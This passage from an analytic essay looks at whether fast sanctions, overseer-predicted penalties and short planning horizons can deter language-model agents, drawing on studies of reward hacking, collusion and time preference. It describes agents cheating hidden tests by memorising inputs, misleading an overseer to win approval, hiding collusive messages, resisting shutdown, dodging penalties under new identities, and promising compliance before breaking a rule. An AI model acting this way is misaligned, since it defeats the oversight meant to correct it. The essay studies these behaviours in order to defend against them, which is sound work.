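MONA suggests a way to make a delayed sanction affect a short-sighted agent. If an overseer's forecast can replace later rewards, it can also replace later penalties. The overseer could predict the fine for each action and deduct it immediately from the agent's training reward or its account. This is an inference from the design, and none of the MONA experiments tested it.

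In the trading example, the fine is 40 and the exchange detects the trick half the time, so the overseer would charge the expected fine of 20 immediately. The trick earns 10, so even an agent that counts only its next reward would refrain. The delay in the window inequality falls to zero, however slow the court is. The designer could then make the horizon as short as the agent's work allows, keeping it further below the length at which long plans become attractive.

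The overseer would have to tell violations from honest orders fairly well. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability of rule-breaking to an actual violation and 10% to an honest order, and charges the agent that percentage of 20. The violation then costs the agent 14 and the honest order 2. The difference of 12 exceeds the gain of 10 from breaking the rule, so the charge deters the agent. With probabilities of 60% and 20%, the difference falls to 8 and the agent breaks the rule. An overseer that was nearly certain could block the order, so advance charges would be most useful when it has good reason to suspect a violation but isn't certain enough to intervene.

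The overseer could refund the charge if no fine came. Refunding it after the cut-off would be fairer to the firm without weakening the deterrent, because the agent would give the refund no weight.

If the overseer accurately predicts the fine the exchange will impose, the agent benefits from violations that the exchange is unlikely to notice. For a version of the trick with a 10% chance of detection, the overseer would charge only 4, leaving the agent a profit of 6. This resembles the loan experiment, where approval that followed the simulated outcome rewarded the agent for exploiting the decision-maker. It would be safer to charge 20 for anything that looks like the trick, whether or not the exchange would catch it.

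Advance charges would shift the weak point from the slow court to the overseer, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step, for instance by making a false order look honest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their one-step agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval.

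### Cheating on longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 long programming tasks, from building a small file reader to building a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking by how much lower the pass rate was on the hidden tests.

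This gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000. Size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

Both cheating and ordinary failure also contribute to the gap. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make the features work together also produces a gap, and this presumably happens more often in large programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as expected if part of the gap came from lack of skill.

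More importantly for the window, the length of a task can differ from the horizon over which training optimizes an agent. A firm could give an agent a short horizon on a year-long project by rewarding it each day. It could also reward an agent for the final result of a one-hour task with hundreds of steps. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the program but did not change how the models were trained. Their results suggest that longer tasks offer more opportunities to cheat, but not that a shorter training horizon would have prevented the cheating.

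The same applies to *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 20 software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agents tried to exploit the environment or the checks on their work. The study has no shorter versions of the same tasks, so it cannot show whether cheating rose with task length. To separate the effect of M from that of task length, researchers would have to train agents with different values of M and give them the same long tasks. Lindner told Filan that realistic demonstrations of MONA were the project's main unmet goal, and that better language models should now make them much easier.

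## Sanctioning language-model agents quickly

A firm that runs a marketplace usually can't choose how far ahead its customers' AI agents plan, but it can choose how to sanction them for a violation, and how soon. Many of these agents now run on language models, so the firm needs to know what such an agent can lose, how fast the firm can take it away, and whether the threat changes what the agent does.

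### What an agent can lose

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists sanctions that a platform could impose on an agent. The platform could lower the agent's score or reputation, so that it gets less valuable work, or take away abilities, such as a communication channel or the right to use a tool. It could also restrict the agent to a few trading partners, suspend it, or ban it permanently. If the agent holds money, the platform could fine it.

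Collecting a penalty quickly doesn't always make it count quickly. If the firm rewards its trading agent for profit net of fines, a fine counts as soon as the exchange deducts it. But another agent may value money only for what it can buy. Suppose the exchange takes the fine the next day, from savings that the agent meant to spend in 60 days. The fine disrupts the agent's plans only then, so at a γ of 0.945 an expected fine of 20 counts for about 0.7. Suspending the agent's access to the market would disrupt its next trade. For a short-sighted agent, the best sanction is probably the loss of something it is about to use.

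Idowu and colleagues also list limiting an agent's planning horizon as a possible sanction. This would make elaborate schemes harder, but it could also stop later threats from deterring the agent. For example, if fines take ten days to arrive and the exchange punishes an agent by cutting its horizon from twelve days to five, the agent will ignore the next fine.

A penalty can also act while a program is still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices for competing platforms and learned to collude. When Chica and colleagues changed the learning rule to penalize any platform that charged more than the market average, collusion fell to almost nothing as the penalty grew. The penalty applied without delay or investigation, though a similar rule in a real market would also punish honest firms with high costs. Once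 a language model has finished training, however, a new penalty can influence it only through what it reads.

### Where the delay comes from

The sanction delay is the sum of four parts:

d = detection + reporting + proof + execution

Suppose the exchange's staff need five trading days to notice the trading agent's trick and one day to file a complaint. A tribunal then takes 60 days to decide, and collecting the fine takes another ten. For an agent with one decision a day and a γ of 0.945, an expected fine of 20 after 76 days counts for less than 0.3, while the gain is 10. If software could decide the case and collect the fine immediately, the delay would fall to six days and the fine would count for about 14. The fine deters this agent if the whole process takes at most twelve days, so the exchange could leave detection and reporting as they are.

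Proof and execution are the easiest parts to speed up. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry for companies run by AI agents, where anyone could check an agent's digital signature and the limits of its authority. They expect a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas confirming that a person is authorized to act for a company can take days. Proving that an agent meant to cancel an order would still require other evidence, because a signature can only prove which agent placed it.

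Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, object that courts settle questions about AI agents slowly and only after the event. They propose registering each agent, having software check its acts against the applicable law as it acts, and making its authority revocable through a "legal kill switch". They list empirical testing of this design as an open question. Revocation may also be slow when the agent does important work. Kolt points out that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause large losses, and that some agents may be able to resist. An exchange that wanted to suspend agents within seconds would need something ready to take over their open positions.

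Detection is harder to speed up. The exchange can spot the trading agent's trick only when the agent cancels its orders, and one cancelled order is weak evidence, so the exchange has to wait for a pattern of cancellations. Agents that collude may also hide messages in ordinary text.

To give colluding agents a reason to come forward, Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting the leniency programs that competition authorities use against cartels. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. On a platform for AI agents, the first colluding agent to hand over its logs would escape punishment, and agents that confessed later would receive less leniency. A short-sighted agent would respond only if the reward, like the sanction, came quickly.

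### Acting before the case is proven

A platform can act before it has proof of a violation. Suppose the exchange suspends the trading agent the day after a suspected violation and keeps it out until a ruling ten days later. If each day out of the market costs the agent 4 and the exchange still catches half of all violations, the suspension has a discounted expected cost of about 14.9, which exceeds the gain of 10 even if no fine follows. Seven days would be enough. Because the agent earns nothing while suspended, a longer wait for the ruling strengthens the threat, whereas a slow tribunal is usually a weakness.

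Making flagged agents wait also punishes innocent ones. Suppose agents place 10,000 orders a day, ten of them illegal, and an automatic check flags 95% of illegal orders and 1% of legal ones. It would flag about 9.5 illegal orders and 100 legal ones a day, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

False flags also weaken the threat, most of all for agents that act often. An honest agent that places 100 orders a day has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If it replaces one of those orders with an illegal one, the chance of a flag rises to 98%. When any flag leads to the same suspension, breaking the rule adds only 35 percentage points to the risk of suspension, compared with 94 for an agent that places a single order. Agents that act often therefore need a much more accurate check, or one that covers their behavior as a whole.

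A deposit is gentler, because the exchange can return it. It shortens only the time needed to carry out the sanction, since the exchange must still detect and prove the violation before keeping the money. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties that grow with repeated violations or with confidence in the evidence. The exchange could combine these ideas by holding a suspicious order for a minute, suspending the agent for a day if a second check confirmed the suspicion, and keeping the deposit only after a person reviewed the case.

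Even a perfect record doesn't protect agents if the party in charge of it is dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, includes a study in which agents from three organizations shared a platform run by one of them. When the host cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports and penalized innocent agents each time. It also let through 71 offenses by its own side and upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. When every organization kept and checked its own copy of the record, none of the same 55 false reports succeeded. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the study shows how much damage a dishonest host could do, but not how likely a host is to cheat.

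The victims didn't adapt when the host upheld none of their complaints. They filed 3 on the first day and 24 on the second. A platform can't count on agents to notice that its penalties are unjust.

### A simulated town with immediate penalties

The same researchers came closest to directly testing swift sanctions on language-model agents. They built a simulated town with ten agents, all based on the same Grok model, which they chose because an earlier simulation with a Grok model had turned very violent. Each agent took one turn per game hour and could talk, work, vote or use other tools, including four for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Crimes earned the agent either money or Influence, a score that raised its pay.

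A victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence as soon as a report was proven. In one condition, proof depended on witnesses, and the probability of proof matched the rate at which police in New South Wales start legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, a signed record of every action proved every accurate report. In Study 2, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did, so Study 3 let them report from anywhere. Each condition had five runs, lasting three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

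| Study and condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| 2, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 3, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| 3, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 3, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so the typical offender offended again on its next turn. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend.

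One agent, Anchor, received 54 of those sanctions. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. In Study 2 it committed 152 crimes without enforcement and about 250 under each form of enforcement. The runs varied too much to say that enforcement provoked it, but enforcement clearly didn't restrain it. In Study 3, offenders also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

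Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agents that received them. This is true of Anchor, but the other agents received only three sanctions in total, far too few to show how an ordinary agent reacts to punishment.

### Why faster penalties would not have helped

The penalty was also too unlikely to deter an agent that cared only about Influence. The researchers roughly calculated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 Influence and a proven report took away 210. At those values, intimidation leads to an expected loss only when the chance of punishment exceeds 80/210, or about 38%. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 even with certain proof, and about 34 with witnesses.

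The expected penalty was smaller than the gain even before discounting, so shortening the delay could not have made it large enough. A penalty of about 242, only 15% more than the actual one, would have been enough with the signed record, but about 500 would have been needed with witnesses.

This rules out one common reading of the result, that deterrence failed a fair test. But a larger penalty still might not have worked. When the researchers removed the benefits of Influence in part of Study 2, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If the agents barely responded to the rewards of crime, they may not have responded to its penalties either. For Anchor, losing Influence was probably the wrong penalty. An agent that seeks conflict might care more about losing its ability to approach or speak to others, which the researchers didn't try.

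The results for the other nine agents are somewhat encouraging. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when witnesses supplied the proof and 9 with the signed record. In Study 3 their crimes fell from 28 to 11 when the signed record replaced witnesses. Hardly any of these agents had been punished, so if enforcement caused the difference, it was probably through the threat of punishment.

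But the agents' instructions also changed. Agents with the signed record were told that a reported crime "is always proven", while those in the witness version were told only that it might be. A model might react to the firm wording without weighing any odds, or it might overestimate how often victims report crimes. The pattern is also uneven. With witnesses, reporting became easier in Study 3, yet the other agents committed more crimes than in Study 2, and in fewer game days. With five runs per condition, chance could explain much of this.

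The researchers never varied the delay, so the town provides no evidence on whether swift penalties work better than slow ones. A useful follow-up would set the expected penalty at about twice the gain and impose it after one, six or 24 game hours. It would also need several offenders with ordinary goals and the same wording about proof in every condition.

### Other experiments with language models

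In some settings, language models change their behavior when a penalty is certain and immediate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models consistently defected in single games with no added rules. The researchers then let the models repeat the game with the same partner, see a new partner's past behavior, hand the decision to a mediator, or sign contracts. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation.

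A contract moves money between players depending on what they do. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so an agent doesn't need to look ahead to see that it should cooperate.

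Repetition works more slowly, because a partner can retaliate against a defector only in later rounds. Cooperation under repetition fell sharply when partners changed, as expected if nobody was left to retaliate. These results fit the idea that delay weakens a sanction, but they don't isolate the effect of delay, because contracts also make the penalty certain and can reward cooperation as well as punish defection.

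Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared more kinds of enforcement in a larger setting. Eighteen agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. An agent could receive goods and then refuse to deliver its own. In separate conditions, agents could pay to punish each other, file complaints with a court, sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach, or hand a trade to a mediator, which carried out both sides together or canceled the trade.

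Mediation worked best, ahead of sanctions and the court. But the comparison used up to 16 attackers that followed fixed rules. Penalties could not change their behavior, so the test favored methods that make cheating impossible. Ng and Shen later tested language-model attackers, whose instructions they improved over six versions, but only against mediation. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not collapse the market.

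Another weakness of sanctions that agents impose on each other is that the punisher has to give something up. Ng and Shen cite a study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues of games with a common fund, in which agents could punish others by giving up some of their own payoff. Traditional language models contributed 69 to 94% of the time, while models trained to reason before answering contributed only 27 to 63% and often explicitly planned to live off the others' contributions. Excluding defectors may be easier to sustain. In another study Ng and Shen cite, the rate of cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut trading links to defectors.

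*Law in Silico* (2025) used language models to simulate people living under a legal system. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that, in single decisions, simulated crime fell when the agents perceived punishment as more severe. This is limited evidence about AI agents, because a model playing a person can draw on what it has read about how people respond to punishment, and may behave differently when it pursues a task of its own.

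### Money, freedom and a lasting identity

Lawyers disagree about whether to build agents that a court could punish. Kolt notes that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear what they would lose if fined or imprisoned. Developers could train an agent to care about its own money, but that would give it a reason to favor itself over the people it works for. Training it to value its freedom might lead it to resist being shut down, which would weaken the most important safeguard. Kolt adds that much of the harm from AI agents comes from a lack of competence, which no penalty can fix.

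Arbel and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their fines rely on an agent's need for computing power, so the agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake. But an agent that needs computing power to reach its goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown. A short planning horizon would weaken both motives, and therefore the effect of the fine, unless the agent needed the money within days.

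An agent must also still exist in a recognizable form when the penalty arrives. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could respond to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed and a clean reputation. Arbel and colleagues would tie identity to assets. An AI-run company would keep its property and debts even if the agents inside it changed, and a copy that escaped on its own would have trouble buying computing power from sellers who deal only with registered companies. Arbel and colleagues concede that this wouldn't work with sellers who choose not to check, so they want the law to require registration and checks.

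Fast sanctions reduce the need for agents to have a lasting identity. If the exchange penalizes a violation within a minute, the agent has to persist for only a minute to bear the penalty. But a ban or a bad reputation stops working once the agent can return under another name. Requiring a deposit would partly solve this problem, because the agent would have to pay a new deposit under each new identity before trading.

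Arbel and colleagues' design favors agents with long planning horizons, because they expect companies that squander their resources to disappear and those with careful agents to survive. Long horizons bring back the dilemma that a short horizon is meant to avoid. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could seize the assets of a company that turned dangerous, and that agents able to prosper legally would have less reason to rebel. Both replies depend on courts remaining stronger than the companies they judge.

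### Preventing violations and training agents to obey

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, blocking the four crime tools reduced crime to zero in all eight runs with the block. The software blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. Two of the three researchers designed the underlying protocol, and all three designed the rules that run on it, but the result hardly depends on their judgment because an agent can't commit a crime with a blocked tool.

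Blocking is therefore the better choice when the rule is easy to state and software can check each act in advance. It works on agents with any planning horizon, including those that ignore penalties. An exchange could refuse any order above a certain size, but it couldn't so easily refuse an order that the agent secretly intends to cancel. In one run where agents had a limited allowance of intimidation, they used it up and then started punching. Agents could still mislead each other with permitted messages.

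Strict controls can also hinder honest work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from changing what an agent does. An agent using CaMeL solved 77% of a set of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. For acts that are only sometimes harmful, a penalty afterward may hinder honest work less than a ban beforehand. Blocking, like fast sanctions, leaves a far-sighted agent free to gather power through permitted steps, so there is still a case for a short planning horizon.

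Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, discusses a more ambitious alternative, legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and principles themselves. If this worked, an agent would obey the rule without weighing the gain from breaking it against a discounted fine. It would obey even if it planned years ahead and the exchange had no chance of catching it.

Kolt expects serious difficulties with very capable agents, because existing law was written without them in mind and they may come to influence it. An agent's instructions can also work against its training. The Grok model's training didn't stop Anchor from attacking its neighbors when Anchor's profile called for conflict, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the model, since the attacks were moves in a game.

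As with McCrary's patient offender, a record without violations wouldn't show whether such an agent respects the law or only fears punishment. The exchange could test the agent with violations that appear profitable and undetectable, but a capable agent might recognize the test.

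## How language models weigh time, and whether that can be set

To place the trading agent inside a window, a designer has to know how heavily the agent discounts the future and be able to change that. A language model usually has no γ to read or adjust, so researchers have to infer a discount rate from its choices.

### From choices to a discount rate

The method comes from research on people. The researcher offers a choice between a sum now and a larger sum later, and raises the later sum until the answer changes. Suppose a model takes $100 now over $104 in a year, but would wait for $106. It is indifferent at about $105, so a dollar in a year has about 100/105, or 0.952, of the weight of a dollar today. This is the model's annual discount factor, γ, and is equivalent to an interest rate of about 5%. With 250 trading days in a year, the daily γ is 0.952^(1/250), or about 0.9998.

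*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on such choices. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The annual interest rates that best fit the models' answers ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's rate of 4.9% was close to the example above.

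If the trading agent weighed its own gains and losses like this, its daily γ would be far above the window of 0.933 to 0.955. It would value the hidden reserve, worth 1,000 in a hundred days, at about 981 today, and would pay 10 for it. An agent at the upper end of the window would choose $100 today over anything less than $10 million in a year, an answer no sensible financial assistant would give.

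A delay in imposing a fine would hardly matter to an agent with these discount rates. Even at 11.4%, a fine due in a year keeps 89% of its weight. Slow courts could therefore deter such an agent, but its patience would not stop it from making long-term plans.

### Patient answers and missed deadlines

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. It measured impatience by κ in the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + κt), which gives the fraction of its value a reward keeps when delayed by t days. κ was about 0.013 a day for people and 3 to 8 times lower for the models. A reward loses half its value after 1/κ days, which is about 77 days for people and between 230 and 615 for the models.

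This patience was not very stable. When they wrote out their reasoning first, a model with 4 billion parameters became more biased toward the present, while a model with 8 billion parameters became more patient. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Goli and Singh reported the opposite of the main result in 2024, that language models were less patient than people.

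Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could apply a deadline. In 960 investment questions, a model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option met. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied in depth, still chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. The size of the reward made almost no difference, and the model responded mostly to the order in which the options appeared.

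Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule of thumb that failed at longer horizons.

Strong models can respect a stated deadline, which is encouraging because a deadline is the closest thing in these studies to a hard cut-off. But an agent that applies one this well may also work out which fines will arrive after the deadline. The idea of a horizon makes little sense for Qwen3-4B in this task, since swapping two lines of text could change its answer.

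### Why the studies disagree

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, which showed how the value of money fell with time. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, but a curve with a constant discount factor γ fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of larger models better.

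Fish and colleagues instead looked for the constant discount rate that best described each model. Their reliability score, which is 1 when a model's answers fit such a rate perfectly, was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. This looks more like a constant γ than a hyperbolic curve, although the score isn't a test of one against the other.

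Both studies included GPT-4o, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Fish and colleagues put its discount rate at 6.7% a year. At that rate, a constant γ makes $100 now worth as much as about $140 in five years, and a hyperbolic curve that agrees with it at one year gives about $135. These curves are too close for one to fit well and the other poorly, so GPT-4o must have discounted much more steeply in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. The wording of the questions may be the reason. In their standard question, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B", whereas Fish and colleagues asked it to make a decision on a user's behalf and give reasons.

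In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families and found no orderly discounting in most of them. In Qwen3-4B's answers, the compensation required for waiting even fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, because the compensation in its answers rose with the delay. Its implied discounting still changed when the researchers switched its written reasoning on or off.

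Part of the conflict comes from which models each study reports. Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent discount curve out of their main analysis, and Tak and colleagues describe models of that kind. Fish and colleagues tested mostly large commercial models. Their finding that newer models were more consistent fits the weak results for small ones, though Tak and colleagues also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

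The sums offered also matter. Tak and colleagues used amounts of $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. In one of their two sets of questions, the least generous offer was $7 in six weeks instead of $6 today, a return of 17%. A model that discounted future money at 11% a year would choose the later sum every time in that set, so any other choice would be an error, and a curve fitted to errors could slope in any direction. I suspect this accounts for some of the disorder, but not for models that often took the smaller sum. Those models may have been choosing answers by position, as Qwen3-4B did with the deadlines and one of the Olmo3 models did in Tak and colleagues' separate task about unknown odds.

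Even the orderly results differ widely. If the hyperbolic curves from Rios-Sialer and colleagues are extended to a full year, $100 now is worth the same as $158 to $257 in a year. At the rates from Fish and colleagues, the equivalent is about $104 to $112. A designer would be overconfident to assume that either range applies to language models in general.

### When preferences reverse

Whether discounting is hyperbolic matters because a hyperbolic agent can change its mind merely as time passes. With a constant γ, moving a gain and a fine closer by the same number of days multiplies their discounted values by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. With a hyperbolic curve, the interval between them has little effect on the comparison while both are far off, but a large effect once the gain is near.

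Suppose the trading agent has a κ of 0.2 a day and will have a chance to use its trick in ten days. The trick earns 10 and brings an expected fine of 20 ten days later. Today, the gain counts for 10/3, or about 3.3, and the fine for 20/5, or 4, so the agent plans to comply. On the day itself, the gain counts for 10 and the fine for only about 6.7, so it breaks the rule. Its preference switches when the opportunity is five days away.

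This agent could truthfully say a week ahead that it would not break the rule, then break it when the time came. A safety test based on hypothetical future cases would miss this change.

Ten days ahead, the exchange could offer the agent a binding limit on cancelled orders for that day. The agent might accept, because at that point it would give up as much as 0.67 in today's value to make sure that it complies. The limit has to take effect before the agent's preference reverses.

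A κ of 0.2 is much higher than any value Rios-Sialer and colleagues found. In this example, with an expected fine of twice the gain, reversals occur only if the fine takes longer than 1/κ days to arrive. For their models that is at least 230 days, so a fine that arrived in ten days would deter at every moment. If a court took two years, an agent with a κ of 0.004 would plan to comply while the opportunity was more than about 480 days away, but would then switch to planning a violation. Prompt sanctions therefore also prevent hyperbolic agents from abandoning a plan to comply, a benefit that the window inequality leaves out.

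However, they don't prevent long plans. Even at a κ of 0.2, the agent would value the hundred-day reserve at about 48, well above its cost of 10. This agent gives in to temptation but still invests for the long term, much as people do.

### Ways to set a model's time preference

The simplest way to set how a model weighs time is to instruct it directly. In a further test, Fish and colleagues stated the annual interest rate the user wanted applied, from 1 to 20%, and offered sums close to the switching point. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94 to 100% of the time. Looser instructions can also work. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when prompted to be future-oriented.

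A designer could therefore write a discount rate into the trading agent's instructions. For a γ of 0.945, the rate would have to be about 5.8% a day, and nobody has tested rates close to that. Applying a stated rate to two sums of money is also much easier than applying it to every decision in a long task, where the agent first has to notice that a step is an investment.

Another way is to change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term options using these activations. They derived a direction from the classifier and added a multiple of it to the activations of Qwen3-4B as it ran. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. A model that started at even odds would then choose the long-term answer 77% of the time.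 Steering in the opposite direction favored short-term answers, and in open-ended writing the model shifted from strategy to the most urgent matters.

The effect is real but small for this purpose. To go from a daily γ of 0.9998 to 0.945, an agent's daily discount rate would have to rise almost 300-fold. The experiment measured the odds of an answer, not a discount rate, so it doesn't show how much of that increase steering produced. Steering could not be made much stronger, because output quality declined when the strength rose from 50 to 60. It also worked best several layers earlier in the network than the layer where the classifier was most accurate, so a layer that is good for measuring a model's time preference may be a poor place to adjust it.

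Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, give some reason to think finer control is possible. (Shenk also worked on the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues.) They gave seven models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, scenarios with time scales from one day to 500 years. Inside every model, the time scales lay roughly along a line with logarithmic spacing, so the step from one day to ten was about as large as the step from one year to ten. With that spacing, the stretch between a ten-day fine and a hundred-day plan takes up about a fifth of the whole range, so a designer would not need great precision to target it.

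But a model can represent a time scale without acting on it. The scenarios stated or implied how much time was involved, and the models registered this, as a reader would. Gupta and Shenk did not test whether moving a model's activations along the line changed its behavior, and they report that the components that best encode the horizon are mostly not the ones that use it. The measurement might still help with monitoring. If the trading agent had a one-day job and its activations pointed to a scale of years, the firm would have reason to look more closely.

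Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one step at a time with agents that wrote a full plan first, on tasks such as answering questions from databases, and found no consistent difference in accuracy. Planning one step at a time may therefore lose little accuracy on well-defined tasks. But an agent that plans this way can still choose each step to serve a distant goal, so the limit doesn't make it value the future less. Training on short-term rewards, as in MONA, acts more directly on what an agent pursues, but no study has checked whether it changes how a model answers when asked to choose between money now and money later.

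### A user's money and the agent's own horizon

These answers may not reveal an agent's own horizon, because a model that recommends waiting may just know about interest rates. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should take $106 next year over $100 now however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the $106 and spend the money today. The rates Fish and colleagues found, between 3.8 and 11.4%, look a lot like what banks and investment funds offer. If the model is relying on that knowledge, the test measures the quality of its advice. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates carry over to other contexts.

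Models might also decide differently when the choice is their own. Mazyaki and colleagues report that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation adopted a future orientation for themselves as AI decision makers. But these models were only answering questions, and their answers don't show what they would give up during a task for something that happens afterward.

The questionnaires also leave out most of what determines whether a sanction works. Their questions involve gains, but a fine is a loss, and people seem to discount losses less. They give delays in calendar time, but an agent might discount by the number of steps it takes. They also have no equivalent to the end of a task.

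Studies of models' conduct have begun to appear. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play games of one to five rounds that set their own earnings against a partner's earnings and an environmental outcome. They then looked for the preferences that best explained the moves. Their model of the player also includes a discount factor and a probability of looking only one step ahead, so that they would not mistake short-sightedness for selfishness.

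They compared the result with the same models' choices in 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study. In the tests, all three models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost none, and they also gave less weight to the environment than in the tests. The gap was still there in the final round, when there were no later rounds to discount or plan for, so short horizons can't explain it. The tests did not cover time preference, but if one-off questions give a wrong measure of how much weight a model gives a partner's payoff, I see no reason to trust them as a measure of how much weight it gives future payoffs.

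The models' behavior in one game was a better guide to their behavior in another. Instructions shifted that behavior in the intended direction, but more in some games than in others. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it 98.5% of the weight in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 42% in a game about a shared resource. Models might likewise follow an instruction to ignore everything after day twelve more closely in some tasks than in others.

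Games of at most five rounds can't show whether a model's horizon is ten steps or a thousand. Abels and colleagues cite a study by Cook and colleagues (2026) that comes closer, because it used models' step-by-step job searches to estimate how they discount the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues left tasks with many turns to later research.

An agent's horizon is hard to infer from its conduct because different motives can produce the same act. Suppose the trading agent breaks the rule for a gain of 10 when the fine is 40 and arrives after ten days. The agent may have a γ of 0.92 and believe that the exchange catches half of all violations, so that the fine is worth about 8.7 to it. Or it may not discount at all and believe that the exchange catches one in five, so that the fine is worth 8. Imposing the fine sooner would deter the first agent but not the second.

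An experimenter could separate the two by telling the agent the odds and changing only the date of the fine. The delay at which the agent starts to break the rule would give the lower end of its window. The experimenter could also offer legitimate projects that bring an immediate loss and a gain after 20, 50 or 100 days. The projects the agent accepts would show whether it is too patient for the upper end. Both sets of trials would have to run within a real task, with some fines due after it ends.

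## Whether the workable range lasts as agents improve

The trading agent's window depends on how fast the agent acts, how fast the exchange punishes it and how soon a long plan pays off. All of these can change, so the window may not last from one year to the next.

### How long real penalties take

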